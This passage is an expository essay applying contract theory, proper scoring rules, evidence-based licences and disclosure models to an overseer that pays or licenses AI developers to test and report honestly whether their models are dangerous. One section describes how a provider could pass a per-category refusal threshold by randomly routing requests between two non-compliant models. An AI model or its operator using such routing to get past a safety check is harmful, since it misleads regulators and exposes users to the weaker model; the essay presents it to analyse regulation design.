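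A good test lets the payment work even when developers have quite a lot of doubt about the test's odds. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, a developer with a dangerous model may believe the probability of a positive result is anywhere from 0.72 to 0.82, and a developer with a safe model may believe it is anywhere from 0.18 to 0.28. A payment of 13.89 for a confirmed admission covers the cost of 10 even at a belief of 0.72, but is worth only 3.89 to a developer that confesses falsely with a belief of 0.28. The expected cost, calculated with the true odds, rises from 3 to 3.33.

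At q = 0.55, the two ranges, 0.495 to 0.595 and 0.405 to 0.505, overlap. Either developer might hold a belief of 0.5. At that belief, the answer "dangerous" has to be worth at least 10 more than "safe" to keep one developer honest, and at most 4 more to keep the other honest. Flat payments failed because of the same contradiction, and no fine is large enough to remove it. Lopomo and colleagues prove more generally that when the possible beliefs overlap enough, the designer can offer only a single contract, and under further conditions the best contract is a fixed sum. This may help explain why real contracts are much simpler than the theory's optimal ones.

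An overseer can reduce its uncertainty by collecting data. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that if the true probabilities belong to a known finite family, a seller can use a modest number of samples instead of knowing those probabilities precisely. For an overseer, the samples might be past test results on models whose dangers later became clear. These would show how often the test is right, but the developer chooses based on how often it *thinks* the test is right. Brooks and Du (2021) add that the optimal scheme may be too complicated for the participants to use.

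If the overseer has no test, it can use another developer's report as the signal, as in Cremer and McLean's auctions. If the two developers' types are correlated, each report is evidence about the other developer's model. This fails if the developers coordinate their reports. Lopomo and colleagues list collusion among the reasons full extraction may fail, along with competition among designers and limited budgets.

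### Licences that pay according to the evidence

The overseer pays in the running example because the developer is free to release its model without a licence. If the law required one, a developer that declined the overseer's terms could not release its model. At q = 0.8, the overseer could then fine any developer 12.5 if it released a model that tested positive. A developer with a dangerous model values release at 10, and its expected fine is also 10, so it gains nothing by releasing. A developer with a safe model gains 4 from release and expects to pay 2.5 in fines. Only safe models are released, and the overseer collects 1.75 on average instead of paying 3.

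Singh and colleagues analyse licences of this sort for evidence of any kind. A provider that wants to enter the market pays a fee C and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence π specifies an amount between 0 and R for each piece of evidence z that a test might produce. This could be the highest price that the provider may charge for its service. The provider's type is P, the probability distribution of the evidence that its model generates. The regulator wants two things:

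- *Obedience*: if P is non-compliant, no licence on the menu is worth more than C on average.
- *Feasibility*: if P is compliant, at least one licence is worth more than C on average.

If both hold, non-compliant providers stay away and compliant ones enter. No one can lose more than the fee, so the scheme satisfies limited liability from the start.

The model comes from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), by Stephen Bates and colleagues, in which a company decides whether to pay a fee C for a drug trial. The simplest licence pays R if the product passes and nothing if it fails. A company with a bad product that passes with probability α will pay for the trial if αR is greater than C. Under the customary standard of a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, bad products are therefore worth submitting whenever approval is worth more than twenty times the fee. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis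 Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) extends the model by letting the company report its type and assigning it a pass mark, a fee and a reward accordingly, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends it to adaptive experiments.

### Why mixtures of models defeat some rules

Singh and colleagues' main theorem is that a menu with both properties exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. The set is closed if it includes its boundary, so a provider exactly on the borderline counts as non-compliant. It is convex if every mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

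Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 85 per cent of dangerous requests in each of two categories, biology and hacking. Model A refuses 98 per cent of the biology requests but only 80 per cent of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so neither complies. If a provider sends each request to A or B at random with equal probability, the combined service refuses 89 per cent in both categories. It therefore complies, although neither model has improved. A user who repeated a hacking request would soon reach model A, which is weaker on hacking.

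The regulator can't solve this by redesigning the licence, because a licence's value to the combined service is the average of its values to A's provider and B's provider. Either the licence is worth more than C to at least one of those two providers, or it is worth no more than C to the combined service, which the rule treats as compliant. The menu therefore fails either obedience or feasibility.

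The proof of the other direction uses the same geometry as Cremer and McLean's. If the non-compliant set is closed and convex, a flat surface separates any compliant distribution from it, and the regulator can scale that surface into a licence worth exactly C to the best-placed non-compliant provider and more than C to the compliant one. A licence can admit a compliant provider only if the provider's evidence is not an average of non-compliant evidence, just as a bet can identify a type only if that type's beliefs are not an average of the other types' beliefs.

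Rules that set a minimum for every category generally fail the condition, because a model that fails any one category is non-compliant. Singh and colleagues suggest two alternatives. The regulator can treat all mixtures of non-compliant models as non-compliant too, but it would then also exclude a provider whose single model refuses 89 per cent in both categories, because that provider's evidence is identical to the mixture's. Or it can regulate a weighted average of the categories, which satisfies the condition. In the example, an average rule with the same 85 per cent threshold would admit A and B along with the mixture, because all three average 89. A regulator that cares about the worst category must therefore either exclude some providers that meet every minimum or admit some that don't, and the theorem doesn't establish which is better.

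### Licences as bets, and three experiments

A regulator may find it hard to list every non-compliant distribution. If the requirement is that some score h(z) must average more than τ, Singh and colleagues offer a licence that works like a running bet. It starts at C, and after n pieces of evidence it is worth

$$\pi_n=\min\Big\{C\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i\,(h(z_i)-\tau)\big),\;R\Big\}.$$

The provider chooses the stakes λ, within limits that keep the licence's value from going negative. Suppose a model has to refuse more than 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and the provider chooses λ = 1. Each refusal multiplies the licence by 1.1, and each failure to refuse multiplies it by 0.1. For a model that refuses exactly 90 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the provider can't expect to gain. For a model that refuses 98 per cent, the average multiplier is 1.08,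 so the licence grows by 8 per cent per request on average until it reaches the cap. With enough evidence, entering is worthwhile for any compliant provider. The provider's choice of stakes is in effect its report about its own model, and the provider receives one licence at the end.

In one of three experiments, Singh and colleagues simulated a regulator that prohibited three probability distributions over three outcomes, and a provider that mixed them in equal parts. The regulator granted the mixture a valuable licence when it tested against each prohibited distribution separately. When it tested against all their mixtures, it did not grant one, and the provider stayed out.

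The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of images in which a model has to tell water birds from land birds. In the training images, 95 per cent of the water birds appear in front of water, so a model can do well by looking at the background. The non-compliant provider trained its model in the ordinary way, and the compliant one used a method that protects the worst-performing group of images. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the compliant provider's licence rose to the cap, after 300 images that the regulator used for calibration. The other provider did not recover its fee. The difference came from the hard images, such as water birds on land. But the regulator knew in advance what to look for, because it had built its prohibited set from mixtures of the ordinary model and random guessing.

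In the third experiment, a simulation, providers had to keep the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions below 0.6. The licence used a score that overstates the gap. If the two groups' predictions are independent, a provider with a true gap of 0.5 has an average score of 0.58, so it has little to win. Such providers were compliant but tended to stay out, while those with gaps of 0.45 or less entered. The score also kept out every non-compliant provider.

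These guarantees apply to providers that know their own evidence distribution and maximise expected profit. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may be risk-averse, make mistakes or coordinate with each other. They also warn that entry fees and the burden of proof may favour large incumbents, which can more easily afford to lose a fee on an unlucky test.

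## Theorems: paying the developer to run tests and report the result

So far we have assumed that the developer knows whether its model is dangerous. If nobody has run the tests yet, the overseer has to pay the developer to run them as well as to report the result honestly.

Suppose again that the model is dangerous with probability 0.3, but now the developer knows only this probability. It can pay $1 million to run a private test that reveals whether the model is dangerous. The overseer can't see whether the developer runs the test or what the result is. But the overseer later learns whether the model is dangerous, and can make the payment depend on that. These calculations leave out what a restriction costs the developer, so its only expense is the test.

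### Why a convex reward makes honesty best

A *scoring rule* is a payment s(r, ω) that depends on the developer's reported probability r that the model is dangerous and on the truth ω, which is 1 if the model is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. The rule is *proper* if, whatever the developer believes, reporting that belief maximizes its expected payment. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, point out that a menu of contracts is equivalent to a proper scoring rule, because the developer reveals its belief by choosing the contract it likes best.

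Savage showed in 1971 that proper scoring rules correspond to convex functions, and a picture explains why. Put the developer's belief x, from 0 to 1, along the bottom of a graph and its expected payment up the side. For any fixed report, the expected payment is a straight line. It runs from the payment for a safe model at the left edge to the payment for a dangerous model at the right edge. Now draw a bowl-shaped curve G, and for each report r choose the two payments so that the line is the tangent to the bowl at r. A tangent never rises above the bowl. A developer with belief x that reports x gets the height of the bowl at x. If it reports some other r, it gets the height of a different tangent at x, which can't be greater:

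$$x\,s(r,1)+(1-x)\,s(r,0)=G(r)+(x-r)\,G'(r)\;\le\;G(x).$$

The picture also shows how much the developer gains from testing. The developer's belief is 0.3 before the test, and afterwards it is 1 with probability 0.3 or 0 with probability 0.7. Because the bowl curves upward, its average height at those two beliefs is at least its height at 0.3. The difference is the developer's gain, which the overseer must make at least as large as the cost of the test.

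A common choice is the quadratic rule. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses a version that pays 100[1 − (r − ω)²], where r is the reported probability and ω is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it gets 93.75 if the event happens and 43.75 if it doesn't, an average of 81.25. If she reports 0.5 instead, she gets 75 in either case.

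### The cheapest payment for one test

The overseer can do better with a simple bet. It pays a for a correct report of "dangerous", b for a correct report of "safe", and nothing for a wrong report. A developer that tests expects 0.3a + 0.7b − 1. A developer that skips the test expects 0.3a if it says "dangerous" and 0.7b if it says "safe". Testing is at least as good as either guess if

$$0.7\,b\ge 1\quad\text{and}\quad 0.3\,a\ge 1.$$

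The smallest payments that satisfy this are a = 3.33 and b = 1.43. The expected payment is 0.3 × 3.33 + 0.7 × 1.43 = 2, twice the cost of the test. Half covers the test and the other half is information rent. The developer gets this rent because it could earn 1 on average by guessing, so the overseer must pay it enough to keep at least that much after the developer covers the cost of the test.

If payments can't be negative, a longer procedure can't reduce this cost. Take any scheme that leads the developer to test, and let A and B be its expected payments from testing if the model is dangerous and if it is safe. The developer could instead skip the test and act throughout as if it had found danger. It would then receive A on average if the model was dangerous and at least zero if it was safe, for an expected payment of at least 0.3A. Testing must leave it at least as well off after paying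 for the test, so 0.7B must be at least 1. Similarly, the developer could skip the test and act as if it had found the model safe, so 0.3A must also be at least 1. The lowest possible cost is therefore 2, which one report and one payment can achieve.

On the graph, this bet is a V with its point at 0.3, the developer's starting belief. The quadratic rule curves gently, so it pays the developer less for a change of belief than the bet does. To get the developer to test, the overseer would have to scale that rule up until the expected payment reached 4.76.

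The cost also depends on the test's accuracy. If the test is right with probability q for both dangerous and safe models, the cheapest bet costs 2q/(2q − 1), which is 2.25 at q = 0.9 and 3.5 at q = 0.7. The cost falls when the answer is harder to guess. With three grades of danger and a perfect test, the overseer can pay 0.5 divided by the grade's prior probability for a correct report. Any guess then earns 0.5 on average, and the test costs the overseer 1.5. Papireddygari and Waggoner solve the problem for any number of possible outcomes and find that the best rule still has a point, but is shaped like a many-sided cone instead of a V.

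### The best bet under a fixed cap

An overseer may not know what the test costs the developer, but may have a maximum payment and want the developer to test even if testing is expensive. Hartline, Li, Shan and Wu studied this problem, and Liu and Saona build on their framework. Every payment must lie between 0 and a cap, and the overseer looks for the rule that gives the developer the largest gain from testing. The best rule is again a binary bet, a V with its point at the prior belief. The overseer doesn't have to know how accurate the test is, because the payments depend only on the prior.

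With a prior of 0.3, the overseer pays the full cap for a correct "dangerous" and 0.43 of the cap for a correct "safe". A developer with a perfect test then gains 0.3 of the cap by running it, compared with 0.21 under the quadratic rule. With a cap of 10, the bet can induce the developer to run a test that costs up to 3, compared with up to 2.1 under the quadratic rule.

Hartline and colleagues found that when a test bears on several symmetric questions, it is best to score the developer only on the one where its result was most surprising. Suppose there are two capabilities, each present with probability one half, and that testing has an independent one-half chance of settling each question and otherwise shows nothing. If the overseer picks one question at random and pays the cap for a correct answer, testing raises the chance of payment from 0.5 to 0.75. If the developer may choose the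 question after testing, the chance rises to 0.875, because it needs only one settled answer. The expected gain from testing therefore grows from 0.25 to 0.375 of the cap. The developer has no reason to misreport its other answer, because the payment doesn't depend on it.

### Fines and the freedom to leave

If the overseer can fine the developer for a wrong report, the rent disappears. The overseer can lower every payment in the first bet by 1, so that it pays 2.33 for a correct "dangerous" and 0.43 for a correct "safe", and collects 1 for a wrong report. A developer that guesses without testing then earns nothing on average, whichever answer it reports. A developer that tests breaks even, and the overseer expects to pay 1, the cost of the test. Economists call this expected payment the *first best*, the cost the overseer would face if it could watch the developer do the work.

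*Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) proves this for much more flexible research, in which the agent chooses both how much to learn and what to learn about. The paper compares the agent to a talent scout. Nobody can verify the scout's opinion of a player, but the scout's bonus depends on whether the player makes the team. The paper shows that a suitable contract can induce any research that leaves at least some doubt about each possible truth. If the agent cares only about its average payoff and can be fined, the contract costs no more than the first best, even though the agent may quit after seeing its results.

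A simpler scheme, in which the principal passes its whole stake in the decision to the agent for a fee, fails because the agent is free to quit. Suppose the overseer gains 10 from stopping a dangerous model and loses 5 from stopping a safe one, and passes these gains and losses to the developer for a fee of 2. A developer that tested would expect 0.3 × 10 − 2 − 1 = 0, so it would be just willing to join. But if the test showed that the model was safe, the developer would owe 2 and receive nothing, so it would leave. With payments of 2.33 and 0.43, a developer that has tested can expect a payment whatever it found.

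Under limited liability, the overseer can't impose the fine of 1. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that research then costs more than the first best unless the developer has a good enough alternative or the overseer asks for little enough learning. In the example, suppose the developer could earn 1 by giving its testers other work. Even an overseer that could watch the testers would then have to pay 2, so payments of 3.33 and 1.43 would no longer include rent. If the developer has no such alternative, the overseer does best by setting the lowest payment for each possible truth to zero, as the first bet does.

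### When the truth never comes out

A scoring rule needs an observed outcome to score the report against, but restricting a model can keep anyone from seeing that outcome. If the overseer shelves a model because its developer called it dangerous, people may never find out what it would have done. The overseer then needs a substitute that it can observe whether or not it shelves the model, such as the result of a later test by an outside laboratory.

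Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, studies payments that depend on a noisy substitute of this kind. In his example, there are two possible truths, and a proxy matches the truth with probability 0.7. The principal pays the agent only if the agent's report agrees with the proxy. Suppose the overseer does the same, paying the developer 1.75 for a confirmed "dangerous" and 0.75 for a confirmed "safe". If the model is dangerous, the developer expects 0.7 × 1.75 = 1.225 from the correct report and 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 from the wrong one, so it gains 1 by reporting correctly. If the model is safe, it expects 0.525 from either report. Because the proxy sometimes confirms a wrong report, the developer also collects a rent of 0.225 if the model is dangerous and 0.525 if it is safe, whatever it reports.

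The table applies Xia's method to the perfect test that costs the developer 1.

| What the payment depends on | Payment for a confirmed "dangerous" | Payment for a confirmed "safe" | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3.33 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| A proxy that flags 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones | 6.90 | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| A proxy that flags 50% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones | 11.27 | 4.60 | 4.27 |
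| A proxy that flags 55% of dangerous models and 45% of safe ones | 24.76 | 22.86 | 12.89 |

Xia proves that with two possible truths, any proxy that is even slightly informative lets the principal induce any research the agent could do. With more possible truths, the proxy must respond to each one in a way that no combination of the others could reproduce. But the cost grows without limit as the proxy approaches pure noise.

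Xia's paper gives two proxies, one with rates of 70 and 30 per cent and the other with rates of 50 and 20 per cent. Neither is the better guide for every decision, but paying based on the first always costs less, whatever the research costs and whatever the principal wants the agent to learn. An overseer choosing an outside test to pay against should therefore consider more than how well the test would guide its own decision.

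Xia assumes that the agent can learn about the proxy only by learning about the truth. If a developer knew which questions the outside laboratory would ask, it could study those questions instead, and the payments would reward it for predicting the laboratory's result.

### Developers that dislike risk

Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.75 receives 93.75 if she reports 0.75 and the event happens, and 43.75 if it doesn't. If she reports 0.5, she receives 75 either way. If she dislikes risk enough, she prefers the certain 75. The rule is then no longer proper for her, and her report understates her confidence.

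Liu and Saona (November 23, 2026) fix this for one kind of risk aversion, in which a person values money z at −e^(−θz) and a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. They convert each payment s into e^(−θs) and show that a rule is proper if and only if the converted payments are tangents to an upside-down bowl. This is the earlier picture with the curve turned over. With two possible truths and capped payments, an inverted V with its point at the prior gives the strongest incentive to test. Its payments depend only on the prior and θ.

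The overseer has to know θ to use this rule. Liu and Saona find that with a rule that works for every θ, the overseer can learn little more than which truth the developer thinks more likely. They also describe a remedy by Lambert (2011), in which the overseer pays the developer in chances of winning a fixed prize. A score of 93.75 becomes a 93.75 per cent chance of the prize. Since there is only one prize, the developer maximises its chance of winning it.

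Risk aversion can raise or lower the overseer's cost, depending on how accurate the test is. Suppose θ = 0.1, so the developer values an even chance of 10 or nothing at only 3.8. Without fines, the cheapest bet that gets this developer to run a perfect test pays 3.42 for a correct "dangerous" and 1.33 for a correct "safe". It costs 1.95 on average, slightly less than the 2 that a risk-neutral developer requires. Guessing the result is a gamble, so a risk-averse developer will accept slightly less on average to run a test that removes the risk. If the test is right only seven times in ten, much of the risk remains, and the cheapest bet costs 3.72 on average, compared with 3.5 for a risk-neutral developer.

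If the test were perfect and fines were allowed, the overseer could pay 1 for any correct report and set a ruinous fine for a wrong one. A developer that had tested would bear no risk, and the overseer would pay only the first-best cost. Real tests leave some doubt, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that hiring a risk-averse agent to do such research always costs more than the first best. Payments must depend on the truth to motivate the agent, and the agent must be compensated for the resulting risk.

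### A search that lasts for months

All these schemes use one report because they involve one test. But the search for a dangerous capability may go on for months, and the overseer doesn't see when the developer finds something. The overseer could ask for findings as they arrive or wait for one report at the end. Li and Libgober work out when the single final report is enough in *Implementing Evidence Acquisition* (2023, revised December 2025).

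In the model, the developer decides each month whether to search, at a fixed cost. Searching may turn up a single piece of evidence, with a probability that depends on whether the AI model is dangerous. The developer sees the evidence privately and could fabricate it at no cost. The overseer pays once, after the truth comes out, and the payment can't be negative or exceed a cap. The overseer wants the developer to keep searching for as many months as possible if nothing turns up. The theorems therefore concern how long a given maximum payment can keep the developer searching, not how to minimize the expected payment.

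The overseer may announce different terms for each month. Because the developer can always withhold a finding and report it under a later month's terms, improving the terms over time would only encourage delay. The only useful way to vary them is therefore to withdraw offers as time passes. If the overseer could see the findings itself, it could raise the reward each month to keep a discouraged team working.

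The problem is hard because the developer's beliefs can change even when its search finds nothing, so a bet that discourages an early guess may encourage a late one. If the search is more likely to find something when the model is dangerous, each month without a finding makes danger less likely. A developer that suspects danger is tempted at the start to skip the search and report "dangerous". After many months without a finding, it is tempted to stop searching and report "safe".

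If finding nothing is no evidence about the model, this conflict doesn't arise. The developer's belief stays at the prior until it finds something, so the bet with its point at the prior is best in every month, and the developer may as well report at the end.

If every possible finding is conclusive, one final report is enough even if beliefs drift. Suppose the overseer raises the reward for a correct "safe" to the cap in every month. If the model is safe, the developer collects the increase whether it stops and says "safe" or keeps searching, because conclusive evidence never misleads it. The increase therefore doesn't make stopping more attractive relative to searching, so the overseer gains nothing by cutting this reward over time. By a similar argument, the reward for a correct "dangerous" can also stay fixed. The best bet no longer has its point at the prior. A higher reward for "dangerous"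 keeps the developer searching longer but makes it more inclined to guess "dangerous" at the start, so the overseer raises it only as far as it can with the developer still willing to start searching. Sometimes the overseer can pay for either of two successive stretches of a search but not for both together.

A final report is also enough if only one kind of finding is possible. If that finding is far from conclusive, the best rule sometimes includes a third option that pays something even if the developer's guess is wrong. A developer that finds an ambiguous clue late in the search may end up thinking one answer is nearly as likely as the other. It is more willing to start the search if it expects a reasonable payment in that case.

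When all three conditions fail, setting several reporting dates can get the developer to search more than a single date would. In one of Li and Libgober's examples, the prior probability of danger is two thirds. Each month of searching produces an alarming finding with probability 1/3 if the model is dangerous and 1/10 if it is safe, and a reassuring finding with probability 1/10 if it is dangerous and 1/5 if it is safe. An alarming finding in the first month raises the probability of danger to 87 per cent. The same finding in the tenth month, after nine months without a finding, raises it to only about 50 per cent. If the tenth month also produces no finding, the probability falls to 19 per cent.

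Li and Libgober calculate that with a different menu for each month, the overseer can keep the developer searching for all ten months if a month of searching costs up to 0.049 of the maximum reward. With a single final report, the limit is about 0.041. If a month of searching costs $1 million, the overseer needs a maximum reward of about $20.4 million with monthly menus and $24.4 million with a single report.

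The advantage comes from lowering the reward for "safe" over time. The overseer starts with a high reward so that a developer that suspects danger will search instead of guessing. As months pass without a finding, the model is more likely to be safe and the high reward becomes a reason to stop searching, so the overseer reduces it. The argument for a constant reward fails here because a developer that keeps searching may come across an alarming finding about a safe model, report "dangerous" and lose the reward for "safe". A developer that stops and reports "safe" avoids that risk.

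With only a final report, the overseer can't lower the reward in this way. A developer that found reassuring evidence in the eighth month would say it found it in the first, to get the more generous terms. Monthly deadlines prevent this backdating because the first month's offer expires before the second month begins.

Li and Libgober also prove that a single report is strictly worse when the prior probability of danger is below one half, both kinds of finding are possible whether or not the model is dangerous, and empty months shift beliefs only slowly. The proof uses a bet whose break-even point moves with the developer's belief. If μ is the probability of danger after the latest empty month, the overseer offers the full cap for a correct "dangerous" and μ/(1 − μ) of the cap for a correct "safe". The second reward falls from 0.43 of the cap when μ is 0.3 to 0.25 when μ is 0.2. Because beliefs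 move slowly, a developer that finds its evidence a month later loses little.

Extra searching isn't always useful to the overseer. A reassuring finding after eleven months would leave the probability of danger slightly lower than the same finding after ten. If the overseer's threshold for allowing a release lies between those two probabilities, the eleventh month could change its decision. Otherwise, the extra month may be worth nothing to the overseer.

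For a real search, the choice depends on what the team might find. A team trying to make a model carry out a complete cyberattack either succeeds or finds nothing. Success is evidence of danger, even if it leaves some doubt about how the model would behave outside the laboratory, so a final report is enough. A broader investigation might find that the model can complete most steps of an attack, which is alarming, or that its earlier high scores came from memorised answers, which is reassuring. If neither finding is conclusive and months without either are mildly reassuring, the overseer may do better to offer terms that expire each month. The developer would still report its finding only once and receive one payment at the end. But such investigations usually produce many small clues instead of one, and Li and Libgober's theorems don't cover evidence that builds up gradually.

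## Theorems: evidence that can be withheld but not forged, and inspections

In Li and Libgober's model, a developer can make up any findings it likes, so the overseer has to wait until the truth comes out before paying. Hard evidence, such as a report signed by an outside laboratory, makes some lies impossible. With such evidence, an overseer that can restrict models by default may not have to pay for the truth at all.

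Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman's *Mechanisms with Evidence* (2019) describes a piece of hard evidence by the set of types that could show it. A house deed with someone's name on it proves only that she is one of the people who own a house. Likewise, a signed report that a model failed a set of biology tasks proves only that it is one of the models that fail them.

### When an honest report is not the best one

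The proof of the revelation principle assumes that every type can send every other type's message. Suppose instead that a developer can, with some effort, make its model look one grade safer than it is, but not two. The three grades are dangerous, acceptable and very safe. The overseer either permits or restricts each model, and it wants to permit the acceptable and very safe ones.

If the overseer permits every model reported as acceptable or better, developers of dangerous models report "acceptable" and get permission. If it permits only models reported as very safe, developers of acceptable models exaggerate by one grade and get permission, while developers of dangerous models can't exaggerate enough to qualify. The overseer therefore gets the decisions it wants only if developers of acceptable models report falsely. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer use a similar three-type example in *Automated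 Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) to explain the failure that Green and Laffont discovered in 1986.

If a restriction costs the developer of a dangerous model 10 and the overseer can't charge fees, the overseer has to pay 10 for every report of "dangerous" to get truthful reports. If three in ten models are dangerous, the average payment is 3 per model, whereas the scheme that allows exaggeration costs the overseer nothing.

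Green and Laffont also found out when the principle survives. Let M(θ) be the set of types that type θ can claim to be. Their *nested range condition*, as Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, state it, is

$$\theta'\in M(\theta)\;\Rightarrow\;M(\theta')\subseteq M(\theta).$$

The condition means that if you can pass for someone, you can also make any claim that person could make. The three grades violate it because "dangerous" can pass for "acceptable" and "acceptable" for "very safe", but "dangerous" can't pass for "very safe". When the condition holds, a type that can claim to be θ′ could also have sent whatever message θ′ sent under the old rules, so the usual proof works.

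Evidence that people can withhold but not forge satisfies the condition. A developer that has passed five tests can show only three, a developer that has passed three can show only one, and the developer that has passed five can also show only one. Goel and Hann-Caruthers study an agent who knows what each of several projects is worth to the principal and can understate those values but not overstate them. They prove that every truthful rule without payments lets the agent choose from a list of projects, and that proving higher values can only lengthen the list.

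Suppose a developer has two possible deployment plans, each worth between 0 and 1 to the overseer, with all values equally likely and unrelated to what the developer prefers. Without evidence, the overseer gets 0.5 on average under any rule. With evidence, the best rule always allows the second plan and allows the first only if the developer proves it is worth at least 0.5. This raises the overseer's average to 0.5625.

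When the revelation principle fails, the best rules can also be very hard to find. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is then NP-hard, even with only two possible decisions and all types wanting the same one. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Accepting a report means accepting every type that can make it, good or bad, so the overseer must find the best combination of reports to accept. With three types it can try all eight combinations, but with fifty there are more than a thousand trillion.

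If the principle holds, the overseer need only consider truthful rules, and it can find the best one with a linear program if the rules may use lotteries. Without lotteries, the problem is still NP-hard when types have different preferences, even with only three possible decisions. Zhang and colleagues give a fast method for cases where all types have the same preferences, such as when every developer wants the mildest restriction.

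### Showing everything at once

Even when a developer can hide evidence but not forge it, the overseer may need a longer procedure if the developer can't show all of it. Suppose the overseer wants to permit a model only if it is safe in both biology and hacking, but has time to watch just one demonstration. If the developer chooses the demonstration, a model that is safe in only one category will pass.

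The overseer does better if it first asks whether the model is safe in both categories and then picks one at random for the demonstration. A developer that lies about one category fails half the time, and if failure brings a fine of 10, a lie worth 10 is not profitable. The claim must come before the request, because a developer that knew the category in advance would make the claim only when it could pass. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) give examples in which such random requests are necessary.

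Bull and Watson (2007) identified a condition, which they call *normality*, that makes the request unnecessary. Let E(t) be the collection of evidence that type t can show, with each piece written as the set of types that could show it. Normality requires that

$$\bigcap_{e\in E(t)}e\;\in\;E(t),$$

which means that the developer can show something that proves as much as all its evidence together. This is true if it has the time and the freedom to hand over its complete file. The overseer then loses nothing by asking every developer for an honest report and the whole file at once. A developer that wants to pose as type t has to produce everything type t has. If it can do that, it could also have produced any part of the file that a longer procedure might have requested, so the longer procedure would not have stopped it.

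In the example, normality holds if there is time for both demonstrations. It may fail if the developer must withhold some of its records from the overseer to protect trade secrets or other people's data.

### What silence means

If every developer has proof of its type, the overseer may not need to ask for it. Suppose each model has a safety score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and the overseer treats a model better the higher it believes the score to be. If no developer disclosed its score, the overseer would treat every model as a 50, so developers with scores above 50 would prove them. The undisclosed scores would then average 25, so developers with scores above 25 would prove theirs too, and so on until every developer with a score above 0 had disclosed it.

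Economists call this *unravelling*. Curello and Sinander (2021), in *Screening for Breakthroughs*, trace the study of verifiable disclosure to Grossman and Hart (1980), Milgrom (1981) and Grossman (1981). When unravelling works, the overseer learns everything without any payment or promise. But the overseer has to draw the right inference from silence, and developers have to expect it to. Experimenters have tested this in the laboratory.

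Unravelling stops early if some developers have no proof. In a model due to Dye (1985), each agent either has perfect proof of its type or has none, and nobody else can tell a person with nothing to show from one who is hiding something. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that there is a single cutoff v* that satisfies

$$v^*=E\big[v\;\big|\;\text{no proof, or } v\le v^*\big].$$

Agents with proof of a value above v* show it, and the rest stay silent. The principal treats every silent agent as having value v*.

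If nine developers in ten have proof of their safety score, the cutoff is 24. Developers with proof of a lower score stay silent, and the overseer can't tell them apart from those that truly have none. If only half have proof, the cutoff rises to 41. Even if 99 in 100 have it, developers with scores below 9 stay silent. An overseer can therefore learn more from silence if it requires every developer to run a standard test, since no developer can then plausibly claim to have no result.

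A developer can also distort how often the overseer sees evidence by sometimes withholding it. Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, describe a court that must set damages at a low, medium or high level, while the plaintiff and the defendant both know the right level. The plaintiff has a document ruling out low damages 60% of the time if the right level is medium, and 40% of the time if it is high. If a plaintiff with medium damages hides the document a third of the time she has it, she shows it 40% of the time, exactly as often as a plaintiff with high damages would.

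Banerjee and Chen call this a *perfect deception*. They prove that if the court doesn't know the parties' preferences, perfect deceptions are the only obstacle to getting the right award. Suppose plaintiffs with high damages sometimes, however rarely, had a second document that no one else could have. The imitation would then be imperfect, and the court could offer the defendant a bet that makes money on average only if the plaintiff's claim is false. In the overseer's case, an outside firm that has tested the model might play the defendant's part.

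### A certificate of safety

In the unfavourable case, a restriction costs the developer of a dangerous model 10 and the developer of a safe one 4. Suppose a developer with a safe model holds an unforgeable certificate of safety with probability 0.9, and a developer with a dangerous model never does. The overseer restricts every model without a certificate.

Developers with certificates show them. The overseer restricts all the dangerous models, along with the 7 per cent of models that are safe but uncertified, and it pays nothing. Wrongly restricting safe models costs their developers 0.7 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.28 on average. Developers of dangerous models lose another 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is what the overseer paid when it bought confirmed admissions. The overseer therefore saves mostly by shifting costs to developers.

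The scheme depends on the overseer being able to restrict models by default. If a developer may release its model without permission, the overseer has to pay the developer to accept restrictions. A certificate of safety then doesn't prevent false confessions, because the developer of a safe model can hide the certificate.

To restrict every dangerous model, the overseer would have to pay 10 to each developer without a certificate. It would also have to pay 6 to each developer that showed one, because that developer could otherwise hide the certificate, take the 10 and accept a restriction that costs it 4. The average payment per developer is 0.37 × 10 + 0.63 × 6 = 7.48.

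An overseer in this position would benefit more from proof of danger, such as a record of an attack that only a dangerous model could have carried out. If every developer of a dangerous model has such a record, the overseer can offer 10 for it and pay 3 on average. No developer of a safe model can falsely confess.

### Whether the overseer has to keep its word

A model without a certificate is dangerous with probability 0.3/0.37, or 81 per cent, so an overseer that restricts any model it thinks is probably dangerous would restrict an uncertified one even without having promised to. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004, 2006) and Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) found classes of problems with evidence in which a principal who can't make promises does as well as one who can. Ben-Porath and colleagues extended this in 2019 to many problems with several agents. They also proved that in these problems the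 principal gains nothing from lotteries, and each agent can be honest without guessing what the others will do.

In the safety-score example, a promise wouldn't help. The silent developers are those with no proof and those with proof of a low score. The overseer would like to give better treatment to a silent developer with a score of 80, but that developer has no proof, and a promise can't create any. The overseer would also like to give worse treatment to a silent developer with a score of 10. It could promise that developer a reward for showing its proof, but the only reward available is better treatment, and the overseer wants the proof in order to treat the developer worse.

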